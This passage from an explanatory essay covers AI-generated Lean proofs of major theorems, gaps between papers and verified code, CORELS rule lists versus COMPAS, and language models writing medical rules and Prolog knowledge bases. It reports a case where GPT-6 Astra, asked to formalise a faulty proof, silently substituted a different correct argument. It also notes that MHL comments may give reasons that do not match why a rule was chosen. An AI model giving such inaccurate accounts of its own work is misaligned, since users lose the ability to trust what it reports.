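| So can the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction | Alpöge and Buckmaster | A rough paper with a clear overall strategy, and a Lean version |
| The generalized Riemann hypothesis, which has consequences for the distribution of prime numbers | Alpöge | An enormous Lean proof only |

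Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the last proof as 17 million lines of code. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified that the Riemann hypothesis was proved. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities used several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, one of the checkers, nanoda, finished in 28 minutes.

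On 4 December, OpenAI published six papers by an internal model and announced that they disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The papers describe exotic spheres. MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) describes these as shapes that can be stretched and squashed into an ordinary sphere, but never smoothly. John Milnor had found such spheres in seven dimensions in 1956. The main paper uses a calculation from knot theory to argue that the new ones differ from the ordinary sphere. The Chinese news report IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* explains that the Lean proof uses a different argument. It covers the central claim that the conjecture is false, but not further claims in the papers, such as that there are infinitely many exotic spheres. OpenAI said that it had not run the Lean check when it added the files to its public collection, so the result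 had not yet had the kind of outside check that the Riemann proof received.

### A justification without a trace

MYCIN could show which rules had led to its advice but not why those rules were right. A Lean proof, by contrast, justifies every step but does not record how the model found it. Clancey found no natural place to stop when explaining why tetracycline discolours teeth, whereas an explanation in Lean stops at the axioms. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

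The missing record may be a loss to mathematics, though it doesn't make the theorem any less certain. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports Tao's complaint that AI companies rarely disclose their models' failed approaches, which often lead to later discoveries. To learn why a model tried a particular step, a researcher would need its chain of thought or something like an attribution graph, and both have weaknesses.

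A complete justification can also leave people with little understanding. In September, before Alpöge and Buckmaster's result, OpenAI published a 166-page proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down under a smooth outside force. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that James Maynard of Oxford told reporters it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting his own Riemann proof "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

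Lean can sometimes help people reach that understanding. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a check of a theorem whose proof he did not entirely trust. According to Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, a team led by Johan Commelin used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify the proof without fully understanding it. But the team started from a proof that its human authors could explain, whereas mathematicians have to extract the strategy of the Riemann proof from the code.

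### When the paper and the code differ

AI companies often publish a written proof alongside the Lean version, and readers may assume that one is a translation of the other. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that this can be wrong even for a school-level problem. They wanted to prove that

x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for that argument in Lean. At x = 0 this factorisation gives −1, whereas the original expression gives 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, but that was no evidence for the argument the user had written.

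Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's September proof. At one point, the paper limits the size of a function using four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the Lean code uses a different argument that needs five. Elsewhere, the two reach different bounds by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean check doesn't show that the paper is right, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models might have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

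The paper may therefore use different steps from the verified proof to support the same conclusion, just as one of Rex's reconstructions could differ from an expert system's reasoning. The difference is that mathematicians with enough patience can check the paper's argument themselves.

### Is it the right statement?

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks correct but refers to natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The statement is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

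People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that leaves the statement true but makes it easier to prove is more dangerous. For instance, if a faulty definition described objects that cannot exist, any claim about all such objects would be trivially true.

The risk depends partly on how much people have to read. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had checked its wording. When the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, its statement relied on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem. This is reasonable evidence that no mistake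 in the definitions made the theorem false, but weaker evidence that no mistake made it easier to prove.

Sometimes the code covers a different theorem from the paper's main one. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proved Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covered only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

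People can also disagree about whether a theorem answers the original question, and rerunning the proof checker cannot settle that. OpenAI presented its Lean proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, "exists" as progress on one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a polemical blog post by Peter Woit of Columbia University, objects that the official description of the problem excludes this weak form of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties.

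### Software and medicine

Programmers can use the same method to prove that software behaves correctly. They write a specification, a formal description of what the program should do, and use a prover to try to show that the program meets it for every possible input. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura recalls that this used to cost ten times as much as writing the program, so companies did it only for critical software such as cryptography. AI has made it much easier. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a file compression library, into Lean and proved the result correct.

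Writing the specification remains difficult. A compression program, for example, should obviously let users recover the original file by decompressing it. A program that leaves every file unchanged meets this requirement, so the specification also has to cover how much smaller the files become. Real applications have far more requirements, and Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use the software.

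AI agents can also write specifications. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) reports that agents working on three real programs produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs show that imperfect specifications can be useful. But a program that passes the proof checker is only known to meet the requirements the agents thought of, and a person still has to judge whether those are the right ones.

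Outside computing, the method suits fields where people have already written the rules down. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that researchers in France have used it to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits. The method also suits parts of medicine. A proof could establish that a program like the Digitalis Advisor never recommends more than a stated maximum dose, but not that the maximum is safe, which depends on evidence from patients, or that someone typed in the right potassium level.

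The jar program has the same limit. A proof assistant could easily verify that the program recommends a pressure canner for every plain vegetable kept at room temperature, but the program would still not recommend one for stewed beef. Checking it against a specification that covered every low-acid food would expose the missing rule, but only if the person who wrote the specification knew that beef is a low-acid food.

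## Rule bases learned from data or written by language models

A search program or a language model can also produce a set of rules before anyone uses the system. People read and correct the rules, and an ordinary program then applies them without a neural network. Every answer has a trace like the one for the jar of beans, and developers avoid much of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

### Rudin's case for readable models

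Rudin argues that models for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, should be readable from the start. An explanation that matched a black box on every case could replace it. If the explanation matches on only 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong on the other 10 per cent, and users can't tell which those are. Engineers fixing a fault also have to debug two models instead of one.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Its formula is a trade secret and uses more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of these at random, about 73 per cent of forms will contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73). COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but she suspects that many don't know about the omission, which they could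 see in a readable model.

Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. She dismisses the graph that DARPA's 2016 call used to illustrate this trade-off because nobody had plotted it from data. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the competing methods differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Reading the models helped the team find problems in the data, and fixing those led to significant improvements.

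She also argues that good readable models are likely to exist, because many different models often fit a limited set of data almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, some are probably simple. She therefore suggests a possible law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well.

### Three rules for predicting arrest

Rudin was part of the team behind CORELS, a program that learns short lists of rules. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, print a list that it learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

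1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

The last line, which covers everyone else, does not count as a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

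Trying every list would take far too long, so CORELS eliminates many at once. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 0.33 of the people, for a score of 0.36. Suppose also that the first two rules of another list already misclassify 0.35 of the people. Later rules apply only to people the first two did not cover, so they cannot correct those errors. The list's score therefore cannot fall below 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37, and CORELS can discard every list that begins with those two rules. Once it has tried or eliminated all the lists, it has proved that no other list made from the same conditions has a lower score on the training data. This took less than a minute for the Florida records.

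For people outside the training data, CORELS was right 66.5 per cent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 per cent. This is a good reason to question the use of COMPAS but a weaker reason to question neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be readable if it were not secret. Random forests, which are learned models that combine many decision trees, are a more relevant comparison. Angelino and colleagues found that rule lists were as accurate as random forests on the Florida data.

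### How a readable rule can mislead

The list predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old man with no prior offences, but not for a 20-year-old woman with three. The trace for the man correctly shows that Rule 1 produced the prediction, but the only justification for Rule 1 is that it helped reduce errors on records from one county. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models do not identify causes and that officials cannot use them to make policy.

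A judge would still be taking a risk by treating the rule as a reason why this particular man is dangerous. Rudin's argument for simple models relies on many models fitting the data about equally well. If they do, slightly different records could have produced quite different rules.

Readable rules can also be unfair. Among people who were not arrested again, both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted an arrest more often for Black people, although the CORELS rule list does not use race. With CORELS, people can at least see which conditions are responsible and argue about them.

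Rudin limits her claim about accuracy mainly to data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age and prior offences. A rule about a single pixel in a photograph would mean nothing, so for images she recommends neural networks with a readable final stage. One such network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. These comparisons determine the answer, but users cannot read how the network judges similarity, which it learned in training.

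### Letting a language model edit the rules

CORELS learns only from the data, whereas a language model can also draw on what people have written about a subject. Language models can maintain rules too. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) argues that hand-written rules were often useful but took too much work to maintain, because a new rule that fixed one case would break another.

Weng had a language model write and revise a program for Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. An early version scored 387 points and then kept returning the ball along the same path without hitting any more bricks. After inspecting a video and a log, the model added a rule that shifted the paddle's target if the program had not scored for a while. This and later changes raised the score to 864, the maximum. In Montezuma's Revenge, a harder game, one run produced a program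 that scored 400 points by carrying out a sequence of 86 set manoeuvres, hardly responding to the screen. People could read that program, but it contained little knowledge of the game.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, adapted Weng's approach to medical records. Their method, MHL, builds a program in five stages:

1. A statistical probe summarises each variable in the training data and measures its association with the outcome.
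2. A medical probe gives a language model the variable names and a description of the task, but no patient data. For each variable, the model writes the expected link to the outcome, a medical reason, a suggested threshold and a level of confidence.
3. The language model uses both sets of information to write a short Python program, with a comment explaining each branch.
4. MHL runs the program on the training cases and shows the model a sample of the errors, including any cases that the previous version got right. The model's instructions allow only small edits, such as changing one or two thresholds or adding or removing up to two rules.
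5. MHL keeps every version that passes its checks, even if it performs worse, and finally selects the one that did best on a separate set of cases.

The finished program makes predictions without the language model. In one example, the first version correctly identified about 95 per cent of positive cases but only about 15 per cent of negative ones. MHL eventually selected the tenth version, which had a better balance between the two rates.

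### Where MHL did better and worse

Xu and colleagues compared MHL with ten other methods on two tasks, one predicting depression from blood measurements in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and the other using a private database of critical-care patients. The table compares MHL with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Half the test cases were positive, and the figures are averages over three runs. As before, missed cases and false alarms both lower F1.

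| Task | Training cases | MHL accuracy | XGBoost accuracy | MHL F1 | XGBoost F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 10 | 53.3% | 52.9% | 62.3 | 52.3 |
| Depression | 3,000 | 56.1% | 67.1% | 62.1 | 66.9 |
| Critical care | 10 | 64.1% | 51.9% | 68.5 | 49.4 |
| Critical care | 3,000 | 70.5% | 75.2% | 72.7 | 71.1 |

MHL's F1 scores make it look better than it is. On these tests, a program that answered "yes" for every patient would have an F1 of 66.7, and MHL never reached that score for depression. MHL had a higher F1 than CORELS at every training size, but CORELS was more accurate on both tasks with 100 or more training cases.

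MHL was most useful when there were very few cases to learn from. With ten critical-care cases, removing the medical probe lowered F1 from 68.5 to 60.1, while removing the statistical probe made no difference. Most of the knowledge encoded in the program for these patients had therefore come from the language model.

With 3,000 cases, MHL was 11 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost at predicting depression. Readability does not explain all of this loss, because the Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up readable effects of the variables, reached 65.2 per cent on the same task.

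Xu and colleagues also trained the methods on very unbalanced data, with 50 cases of one kind for every case of the other. Most methods then gave nearly every patient the more common answer. On the critical-care data, only MHL consistently avoided this. But its prompt included an instruction not to give almost every case the same answer, while the other methods had no equivalent help, such as extra weight for rare cases. MHL also failed badly once. After training on 3,000 UK Biobank cases, very few of them positive, it predicted depression in 97 per cent of the people who did not have it.

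A final test simulated a change in how hospitals assess sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Each method had to adapt an existing model to new measurements using only 40 new cases. MHL had the highest F1 of the seven methods, 68.5, but the lowest accuracy, 58.9 per cent, because it wrongly flagged 71 per cent of the negative cases.

### Prolog files and Cyc

Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to write whole knowledge bases in Prolog. Their program prompts a model for concepts related to a topic, such as Plato, and for the relations among them. It turns the replies into statements, such as who wrote a book or who influenced a philosopher, then repeats the process for each new concept. The program keeps the model's explanation of each relation in the file as a comment, and a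 person can correct mistakes.

They checked ten random lines from each of 25 files on history, literature and philosophy. Of these 250 lines, 99.2 per cent were correct for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 99.6 per cent for GPT-4.1. One error was a badly formed year in a statement about Thomas Aquinas. They also compared 76 statements with Wikidata, a public database, but only 36 matched. Most failures came from the comparison method, such as a search for *Hamlet* that found the 1948 film instead of the play. After correcting for these, they counted 60 of 62 statements as right.

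These results do not show that a language model can write a good medical expert system. The topics were famous, and the files consisted mainly of facts rather than rules for reaching a decision. Garrido-Merchán and Puente tested whether the files worked only by loading them and asking for a concept. Finding the errors also becomes a large job as the files grow. The researchers estimate that producing 25,000 facts would take about an hour and $10.50. At an error rate of 0.8 per cent, about 200 of those facts would be wrong.

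People have maintained large rule bases by hand when the subject was narrow enough. *Beyond Black-Box AI* (Kang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes PEIRS, a system of about 950 rules that added comments to laboratory results. Pathologists maintained the rules themselves, without the programmers that MYCIN's experts had depended on.

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers the common sense that people rarely write down, such as the fact that a person cannot be in two places at once. Over almost four decades, his team built up tens of millions of statements in formal logic. Cyc could derive conclusions from them step by step and show its reasoning. It found some commercial and government uses but never achieved the general common sense Lenat had hoped for.

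In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed joining Cyc to language models. A language model could suggest new statements for Cyc and translate between English and Cyc's logic. Cyc could check the model's output and supply the reasoning behind it. This would combine hand-checked knowledge with a much faster source of new material, but Lenat and Marcus did not report testing it.

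### What the systems record about their rules

All these programs can show which rule or fact they used. They differ in what they record about why it is there:

| System | Reason on record | How the reason relates to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| XPLAIN | Medical facts and a general principle | The Writer generated the code from them |
| CORELS | A proof that no other list scores better on the training data | The proof covers the score, not the medical or social reasons |
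| MHL | Comments, statistics, a table of medical reasons and notes on each revision | A language model wrote the rule after reading the statistics and the table |
| Prolog files | A comment on each relation | A language model wrote both |

In XPLAIN, correcting a medical fact and rerunning the Writer updated both the code and the explanation, whereas correcting an entry in MHL's medical table does not change a program that a language model has already written from it.

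An MHL comment may also give the wrong reason for a rule. Suppose the model lowers an age threshold from 65 to 60 because this fixes several training errors, and then writes that older patients are more vulnerable. The comment is medically reasonable but does not explain why the model chose 60. MHL checks that the code loads properly, but not that the medical reason is correct. If a later edit changed the threshold again but not the comment, the comment would have the same fault as Swartout's canned text.

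MHL's revision notes may be more informative. They describe what was wrong with an earlier version and why the model changed it, which is close to the record Clancey wanted by 1993. XPLAIN's refinement structure showed how the Writer had derived the current program, but not which patients had exposed a mistake in the previous one.

The rules also depend on which language model writes them. With GPT-5.5, MHL's programs correctly identified 89.9 per cent of people with depression but correctly cleared only 19.2 per cent of people without it. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 71.5 and 49.7 per cent. The programs' traces cannot explain this difference, because its cause is in the language models. Older expert systems had the same gap between trace and justification, except that the missing reasons may now be in a neural network instead of an expert's head.

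A physician does not always need to know why a language model suggested a medical rule, because the rule, like AlphaGeometry's proof, can be sound whatever the reason. But testing the rule takes evidence from patients. Xu and colleagues tested their programs only on existing records and say these results cannot replace trials in real clinics.

### Images and open conversation

Weng's Breakout program could read the screen because the ball, paddle and bricks had distinctive colours. Ordinary photographs are much harder. Weng could not imagine a language model writing Python code that would solve ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, without a neural network. Xu and colleagues have not tried MHL on medical scans or free text, and they warn that its rules could become hard to read and maintain with many variables.

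Open conversation is also far beyond these rule sets. MYCIN could process very little English, and Lenat and Marcus wanted a language model to handle the language even with Cyc's enormous knowledge base. Cheng's argument does not prove that rules could never support open conversation.

Weng suggests that robots use small neural networks to identify objects and readable rules to decide some of what to do about them. This would extend rules to tasks that need vision, but the trace would again begin with a network's label, which the rules could not check.
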